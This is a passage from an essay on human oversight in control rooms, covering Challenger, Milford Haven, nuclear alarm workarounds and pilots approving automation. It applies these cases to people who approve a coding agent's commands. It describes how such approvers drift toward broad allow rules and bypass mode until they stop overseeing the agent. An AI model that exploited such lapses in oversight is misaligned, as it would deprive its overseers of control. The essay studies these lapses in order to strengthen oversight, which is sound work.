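The published accounts describe mistakes being corrected this way but give no rate of errors caught or missed. The ambulance supervisors had a duty to check dispatchers' work, so not every correction there was informal. Having several people in a room also doesn't guarantee that one of them will notice a problem. Milford Haven had two operators at its screens, and there is no evidence that either saw the most important alarm of the day. When everyone is overloaded, or the display hides the problem, a colleague may know no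 more than the person who needs help.

### Can watching people work guide design?

Critics of this research have long questioned how much can be learned from a few rooms. Each study covers only one or two sites that were willing to admit a researcher. The ambulance room mostly worked well, according to the researchers who studied it. Badly run rooms may have less mutual monitoring, or they may have plenty of it and run badly for other reasons.

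The ethnographers reply that the studies have accumulated. Martin points to similar forms of organisation and technical solutions across control rooms, and to work by Dave Randall and colleagues that compared several ambulance studies. Comparison can also correct an impression left by a single site. Observations in the ambulance room showed that a larger group may have to shout to coordinate, whereas the Underground studies alone could have suggested that skilled staff coordinate almost silently.

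This reply is convincing but limited. Different researchers observed mutual monitoring in different services, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one workplace. But more case studies of the same kind would not show how much safer mutual monitoring makes a control room.

A second criticism is that rich descriptions of work give designers little to build from. Critics usually cite the Lancaster team's unsuccessful attempt to turn its field notes into a system for controllers. Martin regards that attempt as valuable anyway, because it showed that sociologists and computer scientists could work together. This is a fair point about research, but it might not help an engineer who has to deliver a system on schedule.

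Other studies did produce specific advice. According to AcaWiki, the sociologists Heath and Luff warned against giving each person in the Underground control room a separate display, because colleagues could no longer follow each other's glances. Heath and Luff proposed an electronic timetable that the controller could write on with a pen, so changes would reach everyone at once without disturbing the way people worked. Martin and colleagues wanted to make a dispatcher's selections more noticeable to others in the room, and to show next to each ambulance how many would remain at local stations if the dispatcher sent it.

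The studies contain no tests of these proposals. But the proposals suggest that ethnography is useful in design because a researcher who has watched people write on strips or glance at a diagram can identify what a new system would take away, including things that nobody listed as a requirement. Choosing between two new systems, or finding out how much the loss matters, calls for experiments.

### The approver's view

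With an AI agent, the positions in Suchman's study are partly reversed. The person approving an action has to infer what the agent is doing from a command and a short description, much as the copier's computer had to infer what people were doing from a few sensor traces. An unhelpful approval prompt can leave the approver with as little information as the sensors gave the computer.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called `build`. If it has just changed the program's settings and is about to recreate the folder, the request is routine. If the programmer asked it only to correct a spelling mistake, the request is strange. If another program is using the folder, deleting it could do real damage. The command is the same in all three cases, so the approver can't tell which one applies by reading it more carefully.

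Approvers have some advantages over the copier. They usually know what they want from the task, and they can often scroll back through the agent's earlier steps or ask it a question. Someone who has followed the session closely may have a good sense of the "history of the day", but an approver who has been doing something else has to reconstruct it while the task waits. The next prompt may make that work seem unnecessary, because the approver, like the copier's users, could take the agent's moving on as a sign that the earlier steps had gone well.

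The approver is also often alone at a laptop, where there may be nobody to notice if they agree to something odd or agree without looking. In a control room, a colleague who overhears an odd instruction can look up, frown or ask about it.

Interviews with developers who oversee agents, which a later section covers, can show what approvers rely on in practice. The control-room findings would be less likely to apply to these developers if approvers judged isolated requests as accurately as requests seen in the context of the agent's work, or if a second person who could follow that work caught nothing the approver had missed.

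The second prediction is that approvers will judge a request by whether it fits the work they can see. If so, a lone approver shown an isolated prompt would lack much of what made checking effective in control rooms.

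## How exceptions became routine, 1986 to 2003

By 1998, the staff at Longford routinely ran their gas plant with readings beyond the alarm limits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how a group can develop a habit like this. The group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and it gradually comes to accept the departure as normal. She called this process normalisation of deviance, and her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

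For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan studied the engineers and managers who decided before each launch whether the shuttle was safe to fly. They had far more time to think than operators in an alarm flood. Because they wrote nearly everything down, she could reconstruct from documents how they understood their work at the time, a method she calls historical ethnography. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) lists her sources, which included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She also interviewed some of the main participants.

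### The booster joints

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

Some NASA engineers distrusted the design before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, a joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. This could leave the backup ring too loose to seal. A January 1979 NASA memo called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the basic design but used larger rings and thicker shims, the strips of metal that tighten the fit.

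After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) into one of the rings. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had caused the damage and began testing other ways of applying it. Over the next three flights, the boosters that NASA recovered had no damaged rings.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged rings in both boosters. This time the engineers justified flying again with a safety margin of 0.005 inches, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". The next flight, in April, had some ring erosion and landed safely. NASA now accepted damage up to a calculated maximum in a joint where gas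 was never supposed to reach the rings.

Vaughan found the same sequence in the records for one launch after another. Engineers noticed unexpected damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the shuttle then flew without disaster, their conclusion became a precedent for the next decision, so over time they accepted more and more erosion.

In January 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past the first ring in several joints, and in one the heat reached the backup ring. Thiokol's engineers told NASA that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". They relied partly on the backup ring, which NASA had formally stopped treating as dependable in 1982.

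A flight that April did more damage. In one nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring held, but the gas had started to erode it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later explained that the calculation had assumed the first ring would seal. In July he placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

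Mulloy waived it because of a change to the leak test. Before a launch, technicians pumped air into each joint to check the rings. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty alone could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring. At 200 pounds, the air would blow through the putty and test the ring itself, but it also left holes through which hot gas could reach and damage the ring during launch. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent when NASA doubled the original pressure of 50 pounds, and to 88 per cent when it doubled the pressure again. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection. They accepted more frequent damage in return for better evidence that each ring could seal.

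By January 1986, nine of the previous ten flights had come back with erosion, soot or heat marks at the rings. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers argued against launching in the cold. The joints would be at 31 degrees Fahrenheit, just below freezing, at launch. But gas had also got past the rings on a flight with joints at 75 degrees, so the damaged flights did not clearly show that cold was the cause.

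Including the undamaged flights in the comparison would have made the danger clearer. In the Commission's list, all four flights with joints below 65 degrees had damage, compared with about half of the warmer flights. A year earlier, Mulloy had asked Thiokol to review every incident of erosion, but a list of incidents leaves out the flights that had none.

### People who followed the rules

The Commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had broken rules and ignored their engineers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the managers' decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan chose the case because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial of the alleged violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them.

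At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. Members of the Commission took "waiving" the launch constraint to mean ignoring it. A NASA procedure written before the first flight also required engineers to decide whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable. To the people who filled in the charts, the words "acceptable risk" meant that they had followed this procedure. Feynman was astonished to find the words on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too.

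The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the charts and risk assessments that supported earlier launches. Vaughan attributes their change of standard partly to the order in which they received the evidence. Some of it was mixed, since several clean flights might follow a damaged one, suggesting that a repair had worked. Some was weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, the engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

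Money and deadlines also affected what people worried about. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent much more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was an expensive loss. He said of the joints, "we were just eroding O-rings".

The review system was supposed to catch errors of judgement, but senior managers depended on summaries from the people whose judgement they were reviewing. Engineers at the lowest level might argue all day over a thick set of charts, but by the top level the material had been cut to two pages, covered in ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone intending to hide anything. After the cold launch of January 1985, managers at the top review received a single reference to the damaged rings, which described the damage as acceptable.

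Vaughan concludes that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Her evidence about the rules is convincing, but her account of the engineers' agreement is more open to dispute. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice-president that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying with the problem, warned of a catastrophe and asked for a team to solve the problem. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official category that NASA applied to more than 700 parts, and that Boisjoly still considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night before the launch. This may explain why his managers were not more alarmed. But Boisjoly also wrote that if the same failure happened in a joint between two sections, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold. That does not sound like a routine warning, and a group can normalise a problem even though some of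 its members keep objecting.

### Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing. Foam had fallen from the tank many times before. In *System Effects*, Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam, doubted that it was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

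The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compares NASA's decisions about foam with its decisions about O-rings, under a heading that includes "the normalization of deviance". Foam may have come off on every mission. The board found "a pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA and too little engineering evidence to justify it.

Vaughan joined the board's staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* credits her with writing most of the chapter, so the board's use of the idea is not independent support for it. The repeated loss of foam is documented regardless, but the parallel with Challenger is largely her interpretation. Columbia is also less purely a case of people following rules, because the board found that an informal chain of command had developed outside the rules.

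After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed every critical part, hired more safety staff and promised to treat the shuttle as experimental. These reforms later weakened, though NASA never had to reject the lessons behind them. Its budget shrank, and according to Vaughan, each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a proven vehicle, which made it easier to justify cutting the safety staff again.

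### The drum at Milford Haven

A control room can also lose a protection without anyone noticing on an ordinary shift. At the Milford Haven refinery, where operators missed an important alarm during a flood of alarms in 1994, an automatic system originally pumped any liquid out of the drum in front of the flare. The refinery replaced it with a manual step in 1991. HSE found that staff seldom performed this step and had no written procedure for it. The change increased the time needed to empty the drum from less than 30 minutes to more than 15 hours.

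The refinery had not assessed what the change might do. For about three years, the slower system presumably seemed adequate, because a drum that rarely fills does not need to empty quickly. Every quiet shift gave the staff another reason to think so, but the drum never received a large amount of liquid on those shifts. To use the manual step on the day of the explosion, the operators would have had to notice the drum's alarm during the flood and then remember an unfamiliar task without instructions.

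Milford Haven only partly fits Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers measured the damage after each flight and recorded why they accepted it, so she could trace how the standard loosened. At the refinery, a single unassessed change removed most of the protection, and working without it became routine. The case is better evidence that uneventful operation can hide the loss of a safeguard than that safeguards disappear in small steps.

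### Drift that ends harmlessly

Organisations often relax their standards, and usually nothing terrible follows. Researchers apply the label "normalisation of deviance" mostly after a disaster, when they already know which exception to look for. NASA flew the shuttle with accepted flaws in many of its parts. If the O-rings had held and another part had failed, an investigator could probably have found similar waivers for that part. Relaxing a standard is also sometimes correct, because the original limit was too cautious.

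Vaughan can answer part of this objection because the documents she used were written before the accident. She focused on the O-rings with hindsight, but the documents already recorded the calculation of 0.090 inches and the launches that NASA approved based on it. They establish that the standard widened, but not how often such widening ends in disaster, because she did not follow a comparable set of parts that never failed.

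One can also judge a relaxed standard without knowing the outcome, by asking whether people had learned anything new besides the fact that nothing had gone wrong. A calculation and a laboratory test gave the 1984 limit some support. By the summer of 1985, the damaged nozzle joint had contradicted the calculation. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have made him doubt the analysis of the other joints too. Anyone at NASA could have raised the same doubt in July 1985 with the measurements then available. The objection is therefore strong against using normalisation of deviance to predict accidents, but much weaker against using it to spot a standard whose justification has failed.

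### Companies that build AI and people who approve its actions

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to organisations that build AI. It argues that these companies face four conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners: pressure to release products, a habit of taking past success as evidence of safety, loss of information about risks between departments, and weak outside oversight. A company could therefore complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards a disaster.

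As evidence, Barkett and colleagues point to the departures of safety researchers and to changes in companies' safety policies. They admit that such changes could also mean that a company is learning. To tell the two apart, they propose comparing successive versions of the policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalising deviance. They do not carry out this test. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA, but this does not show how often drift leads to accidents.

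The habit of treating an uneventful past as proof of safety is the condition most likely to carry over to people who approve an agent's actions, though none of this is about them. A programmer alone with a coding agent has no review board, safety department or layers of management in which a warning could get lost.

Suppose a programmer spends a week approving `npm test` and then adds a rule allowing it. After another quiet week, she gets tired of approving similar commands and allows everything that begins with `npm`. The new rule also covers `npm publish`, which can release her code to the public. A month later she turns on bypass mode for a long task and forgets to turn it off. Each of these three small decisions seems reasonable after the days before it, and she stops overseeing the agent without ever deciding to.

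A programmer approving an agent's actions can widen a standard more easily than NASA's engineers could. They had to produce an analysis and defend it in a meeting, but she can do it with one keypress while a prompt is in her way. She may also receive fewer warnings. NASA's inspectors took the boosters apart after a flight and measured the O-rings, whereas a programmer who gets working code may never look at what the agent did to produce it.

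But she may be right to relax. If she has checked the agent's work carefully for a month and found it reliable, a broader rule could reflect what she has learned. A growing list of allow rules therefore does not by itself show that deviance has become normal. That depends on whether she had evidence about the actions the new rule covers, or only a run of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

If most approvers turned off the prompts on their first day, or kept the same settings through months of trouble-free use, their behaviour would not resemble the gradual drift at NASA.

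The third prediction is that oversight will erode mainly because settings and habits become more permissive after each uneventful session, rather than because of one bad decision.

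## How nuclear operators reworked their alarms, 1994 to 2000

At NASA and at Longford, staff got used to working outside their own limits, and investigators later counted this among the causes of the disaster at each. Operators at Canadian nuclear power stations in the 1990s also altered alarm limits and silenced alarms, but Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, who watched them work, concluded that these changes helped them keep track of the plant. Such changes are workarounds, which are informal changes that operators make to a system or procedure so that they can do their work.

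### Watching ordinary shifts

Researchers already accepted that operators search actively for information during an emergency, but they knew less about ordinary shifts. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, a talk about the team's first study, Roth describes a common assumption that normal operation is a vigilance task. Psychologists use this term for watching a long time for a rare signal, as a radar operator might.

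The team went to two Canadian plants. The older control room used hard-wired instruments almost entirely, so each meter or light had its own fixed connection to the plant. The newer one relied slightly more on computers. According to *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total. They looked for both established practices and techniques that nobody had written down.

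In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, Kluge (2014) draws on Vicente's accounts to describe a Canadian control room of this period, where a single large room held the controls for four reactors. Each operator ran one reactor with the help of support staff and could see the panels and alarms of the other three. Operators could therefore monitor one another's work, as ethnographers had found staff doing on the London Underground.

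Two hundred hours divided among 27 people is about seven and a half hours each. That is long enough to see an operator do something odd and ask why, but much too short to learn how often such actions cause trouble.

### A noisy background

Kluge writes that a visitor to a control room first notices how quiet it is. The Canadian researchers nevertheless described the operators' problem as noise, meaning information that changed constantly but meant little. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) reports, as its central finding, that operators struggled mainly to pick out the signs worth pursuing from many others, rather than to notice a faint abnormal sign while everything else was still.

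Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, averaged 730 "alert" alarms a day, or about one every two minutes, and another 5,970 "information" alarms, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering colloquium. In March 1997, half of the alert alarms came from 70 points in the plant, out of a total of around 11,000 alarms. The numbers varied with the time of day and the day of the week, which showed that routine maintenance was setting off many of the alarms.

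An alarm caused by maintenance can be accurate and still give the operator no new information. Suppose technicians shut off a pump in the morning to replace a seal. The flow drops to zero and the low-flow alarm goes off, as the operator who authorised the job expected. If the same alarm goes off that night, after the pump has gone back into service, something is wrong. The flow reading is the same both times, so to tell the two apart the operator needs the maintenance schedule, the shift log or a call from the technicians, none of which is part of the alarm system.

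The same knowledge can make a missing alarm suspicious. If the technicians report that they have shut off the pump and no alarm follows, the alarm may be broken, or they may have shut off the wrong pump.

The researchers called this knowledge-driven monitoring. An operator who has heard at handover that a valve leaks will check the tank beyond it without waiting for an alarm. The researchers thought the work was closer to problem-solving than to vigilance, and that it made much the same mental demands in normal operation as in an emergency. A separate group, Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), also described nuclear operators constantly shifting their attention between conflicting activities.

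### Finishing the design

At both plants, the operators had adapted the control room for this work. They reduced meaningless changes, made important readings stand out and created information that the designers had not intended to provide. Roth calls this "finishing the design", a phrase that is generous to the operators because it implies that the designers left work unfinished.

One workaround was to make a temporary alarm by changing an existing alarm's set point, the reading at which it goes off. Suppose an operator is filling a tank and wants to stop at 60 per cent, but the high-level alarm goes off at 85. She can lower the set point to 60 and use the alarm, normally a warning of trouble, as a reminder to stop filling. She can then do other work without having to keep checking the level or rely on her memory.

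But an alarm with only one set point can't do both jobs. Once it has gone off at 60 per cent, it will not go off again at 85. If she acknowledges it and a phone call then distracts her, the tank no longer has its original protection. A colleague who takes over the desk may also wonder why a tank at 60 per cent is in alarm. Designers later adopted the idea. A 2002 report for the US nuclear regulator by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, lists temporary alarms and adjustable set points among the features of advanced control rooms.

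Operators also left physical reminders, such as a note beside a meter or an open chart recorder door, to mark one instrument among hundreds of similar ones as needing attention. These work much like the paper strip that air traffic controllers pulled out of line. They are visible to everyone in the room, take almost no effort and leave the alarm system as it was. But they don't change when the plant does. A note may stay up for weeks after a repair, and someone who didn't write it may not know what it was for. If there are enough old notes on a panel, operators will stop noticing new ones.

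Silencing known noise is harder to judge. O'Hara and colleagues cite the Canadian team's example of operators who manipulated an automated feature to keep nuisance alarms from sounding. If the low-flow alarm keeps going off while technicians work on the pump, silencing it makes the next unexpected alarm easier to notice. At Sizewell B, silencing the 70 busiest points would have halved the alert alarms, but the operator would not have heard an alarm if one of those points had developed a real fault.

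Silencing an alarm becomes more dangerous when the alarm stays silenced after the reason for it has ended. When a pump goes back into service, for example, somebody has to remember to restore its alarm. At the American nuclear plant Nine Mile Two, managers treated alarms left in this state as a problem in their own right. *Report to the Plant Manager* (Booth, 1991) sets out a programme to remove alarm windows, the labelled tiles that light up on a panel, that were either lit or "defeated". The plant had completed more than 90 of the 133 changes it had identified for this purpose. It wanted the board to be nearly dark at full power so that a lit window would stand out. Defeating an alarm also darkens its window, however, so operators can no longer assume that a dark window means all is well.

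When operators doubted their instruments, they could ask someone to go and look. Kluge describes operators phoning a worker in the plant to inspect a component and report back, and calls field operators "human sensors" because they check whether the instruments are right. This workaround adds more than the others because it supplies evidence from outside the control room. An operator can't discover that a display is wrongly showing a stuck valve as open, as happened at Milford Haven, by reading that display more carefully.

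A field report describes only one component at one moment, and the worker may look only at what the operator asked about. The report may also be unwritten, remembered only by the worker and the operator. An operator who hears at ten o'clock that a pump is fine may treat this as settled and stop checking the pump for the rest of the shift.

### A plant with more computers

Vicente, Roth and Mumaw then studied a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports on roughly 88 hours of observation of eleven operators. The findings suggest that computers changed the kind of work needed to finish the design.

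A hard-wired meter has one position and one scale, so operators had to add whatever the panel lacked. On a computer, an operator can display the same reading over an hour or a week, as a number or a graph, alone or beside others. The designers have left these choices to the operator, who has to pick a few that suit the situation. Operators in the computerised plant therefore needed to know more about the interface, as distinct from the reactor.

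In a passage that O'Hara and colleagues quote, the researchers suggested that flexible displays might reduce the need for workarounds, because operators could arrange information to fit the moment. But operators might equally spend more time arranging information and less time monitoring the plant. O'Hara and colleagues found evidence of this second outcome in published research, site visits and simulator studies. When the workload was high, operators called up fewer displays and so missed information that might have mattered.

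O'Hara and colleagues describe a hospital system that automatically rearranged patients' readings on the screen. Its users restored a fixed layout by plugging in fake input modules, which supplied no data but made the software keep the graphs where they wanted them. They could then read the screen at a glance, but the system now had channels that measured nothing, which a newcomer could easily misunderstand.

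The follow-up study also found that operators regulated their workload to keep it within what they could handle. An older series of field studies by Sperandio (1978) illustrates this in air traffic control. O'Hara and colleagues recount that a controller with one to three aircraft worked out the best path for each, considering its course, speed, height and type. With four to six, the controller encouraged pilots to fly at uniform speeds along standard paths. With more than six, the controller kept aircraft waiting in stacks and fed them one at a time into a single stream.

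The controllers gave up their least important aims first. They sacrificed passengers' comfort and pilots' preferred altitudes early, then some efficiency, but kept working to prevent collisions. Skilled controllers could handle more traffic because they had learned when and how to change methods. Delegating to an assistant helped less than expected because, as traffic grew, the assistant's work depended more on the controller's and the controller had less time to explain it.

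Regulating workload in this way saves the operator's remaining attention for what matters most. It adds no information, and it can hide how close the operator is to the limit. A supervisor who checked only whether aircraft stayed apart would think a controller with three aircraft and one with eight were doing equally well, although the second had dropped nearly every other aim. Sperandio warned that researchers who overlook such changes in method can draw the wrong conclusions about performance.

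### Telling a useful workaround from a harmful one

Someone who has just read about Challenger could see all this as the early stage of decay, and the field studies can't rule that out. They covered normal operation, and their published findings don't include a count of workarounds that went wrong. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) shows that the third plant belonged to the same research programme as the first two, so the agreement among the three plants is not independent confirmation either.

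Unlike accident investigators, the Canadian team studied working plants and looked for strategies that helped. If an operator silenced the pump alarm, an investigator might have called it "complacency" and the field researchers might have called it "noise reduction", and either could have been right.

Whether an operator broke a rule does not determine whether the action was safe. O'Hara and colleagues report that some nuclear operators used approved procedures to stop automatic systems from starting when the operators did not want them to. This complied with the rules but defeated part of the design. NASA's waivers also complied with the rules. An operator who puts an unauthorised note on a panel has perhaps broken a rule about tidiness and made the plant slightly safer.

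A better way to judge a workaround is by whether it gives the operator more information about the plant or only fewer interruptions. This distinction is not in the field studies, but their examples fit it fairly well. An operator can set a temporary alarm to learn when a tank reaches a level she cares about, or call the field to learn whether a valve is really open. Cancelling alarms unread, as operators did at Milford Haven, only reduces interruptions.

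Silencing an alarm known to be noise can help an operator monitor the plant or leave her unaware of a real failure, depending on what she knows. If she silences the pump alarm because the technicians have promised to call when they finish, she has another source for the same information and can hear the other alarms better. She has no other source if she silences it because it has gone off nine times and has always been harmless. The two actions would look identical in the plant's log, so someone would have to ask her how she would find out if the pump really failed.

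The test is only a first way to sort the workarounds. The temporary alarm at 60 per cent passes, but the tank can still overflow, and an operator who sets twenty temporary alarms adds to the noise. Workload regulation fails if the test is strictly applied, yet a controller who refused to simplify anything would lose track of the aircraft. For workload regulation, the test result matters less than which aims the operator has dropped and whether anyone returns to them after the rush.

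People who approve an agent's actions can change their prompts at least as easily as operators could change their alarms. Suppose two programmers are tired of prompts. The first allows every command that only reads files, so each remaining prompt concerns a change. She also requires a prompt before anything leaves her computer, and has the agent work in a separate copy of the project, where she can compare the files before and after. The second allows every command that begins with `git` and leaves the agent unattended. Both now answer fewer prompts, but only the first can see more clearly what the agent is doing.

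Evidence about how people use allow rules therefore has to include what else those people look at. If nearly all approvers kept the default settings, or if their changes only reduced interruptions, they would have little in common with the operators in the Canadian control rooms.

The fourth prediction is that approvers will rework the prompt system to suit themselves, and some of their changes will improve oversight while others remove it.

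## Pilots asked to consent to what the machine proposes, 1998 to 2001

Unlike an alarm, which goes off after something has happened in the plant, an approval prompt comes before the action. Its closest earlier form comes from aviation, where researchers use the term "management by consent" for an arrangement in which a machine proposes an action and may take it only after a person agrees. The Airbus A320 airliner, for example, could follow a programmed descent from cruising altitude but would not begin until a pilot took an action to allow it. Around the end of the 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked airline pilots what they thought of management by consent, then tested how well pilots did it.

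### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often place such arrangements on a ten-level scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels below follow the version in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999).

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
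| 2 | Lists every option |
| 3 | Lists a few options |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report |
| 10 | Acts entirely without the person |

Management by consent and approval prompts are both level 5. An agent can operate at several levels within one task. For example, it may read files without asking but ask before changing one. An allow rule moves a class of actions from level 5 to about level 7 or 8, depending on how much the agent reports afterwards.

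At level 5 the person sees one proposal and no alternatives. The ambulance dispatchers Martin studied could look down a list for a better choice, but someone answering an approval prompt has to think of one without help.

Dekker and Woods object that the scale leaves out the difficult part of the person's job, which is deciding whether and when to step in. They studied management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the person intervenes. Air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through invented incidents in a future system where aircraft chose their own routes. Controllers who wanted to intervene early struggled to justify doing so, because nothing had clearly gone wrong yet. If they waited, they had to take over as the situation got worse.

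Management by consent removes this timing dilemma because the machine stops at a definite point and waits, but the person still has to know enough to give a sensible answer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people in this position might not know enough. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" starts with designers who consider human operators unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. They have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, which can be harder than the work that was automated.

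Operators who rarely run the process themselves get out of practice. Yet the computer is most likely to hand back control when conditions are unusual, so they need more skill than before.

Companies often give decisions to a computer because it can make them faster than a person or take more factors into account, then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge pointed out that the person cannot follow such decisions in detail as the computer makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

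Consent gives the person something to do between failures, which may help. But a programmer who used to write file-deletion commands and now only approves them may gradually become slower to notice a mistake in one, because she no longer practices writing them. Bainbridge's paper was an analysis rather than an experiment, so it gives reasons to expect poor checking but does not measure it.

### What pilots said they wanted

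Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, compared management by consent with management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and gave control as their main reason.

The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a high workload, or were doing a task that was not critical. Giving up consent for a minor task makes sense because a mistake would do little harm. But time pressure and high workload make checking harder without making the machine's proposal more likely to be right. A busy pilot might still reasonably give up a check that would be too hurried to catch anything.

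Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point. Many also thought it was too easy or too difficult to override, and some thought both. A later review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), cites a study in which more than 75 per cent of the override problems pilots reported concerned reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control. A pilot can usually switch the autopilot off, but giving it a corrected instruction takes longer, so pilots benefit from catching a bad proposal before agreeing to it.

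The survey shows what pilots liked, which is weak evidence of how well they could judge the machine's proposals. A pilot who must press a button before anything happens will probably feel in control whether or not the proposal is sound.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

For their experiment in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios each. During each descent, the pilots responded to a series of clearances, which are air traffic control instructions such as an order to descend to a certain height. The researchers wanted to know what would happen with data link, a planned system for sending clearances to the cockpit as digital messages. The aircraft's computers could load these messages directly but would carry them out only after a pilot authorised them.

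Each scenario contained one conflict, different each time, so the 30 pilots had 240 chances in total to catch one. The researchers also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break a rule, clash with some other limit on the flight, or be impossible, such as an order to "descend" to a height above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly, doing less or more than the pilot expected or doing the task in an unexpected way.

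The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

When a pilot changes the runway, a flight management computer can do more than the pilot asked. Pilots program the computer with the runway they will use and the heights at which they must pass certain points on the way down. According to Olson, some of these computers delete all the height limits when a pilot enters a different runway. The designers had assumed that a new runway would usually mean landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if air traffic control has only moved the flight to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. The pilot confirms that the new runway is in the computer and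 may then fly through a height limit that the computer has deleted.

Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look for signs that the system has done what they expected. This works well for noticing that an expected change has not happened, as when a pilot expects a new runway and still sees the old one. But pilots have no reason to look for a deletion if they don't expect the computer to delete anything.

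People can also notice an unexpected problem if the display draws attention to it, for instance with a flashing light or a change of colour. Olson and Sarter concluded that both ways of noticing problems had failed, because pilots had difficulty predicting what the automation would do and it gave them poor feedback about what it was doing. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page showing an error missed it among rows of similar numbers.

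Olson (1999) reports in the abstract of a doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and also with low trust in the automation. The first result is unsurprising, because a pilot who trusts the source of a clearance has less reason to question it. The second may have arisen because pilots who distrusted the automation used it less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do, though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, distrusting a machine is evidently not enough to make someone good at checking it.

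The experiment is good evidence that trained professionals can consent to things they would have refused if they had understood them. It may even overstate how well pilots notice conflicts, since every descent contained one and a pilot could have begun to expect trouble after a few. The comparison between the two kinds of conflict is less reliable because it rests on eight conflicts, and the researchers might have happened to choose implementation conflicts that were harder to see. The explanation in terms of expectations makes this less likely, because it gives a reason why implementation conflicts would generally be harder to see.

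### Does it help to type the instruction yourself?

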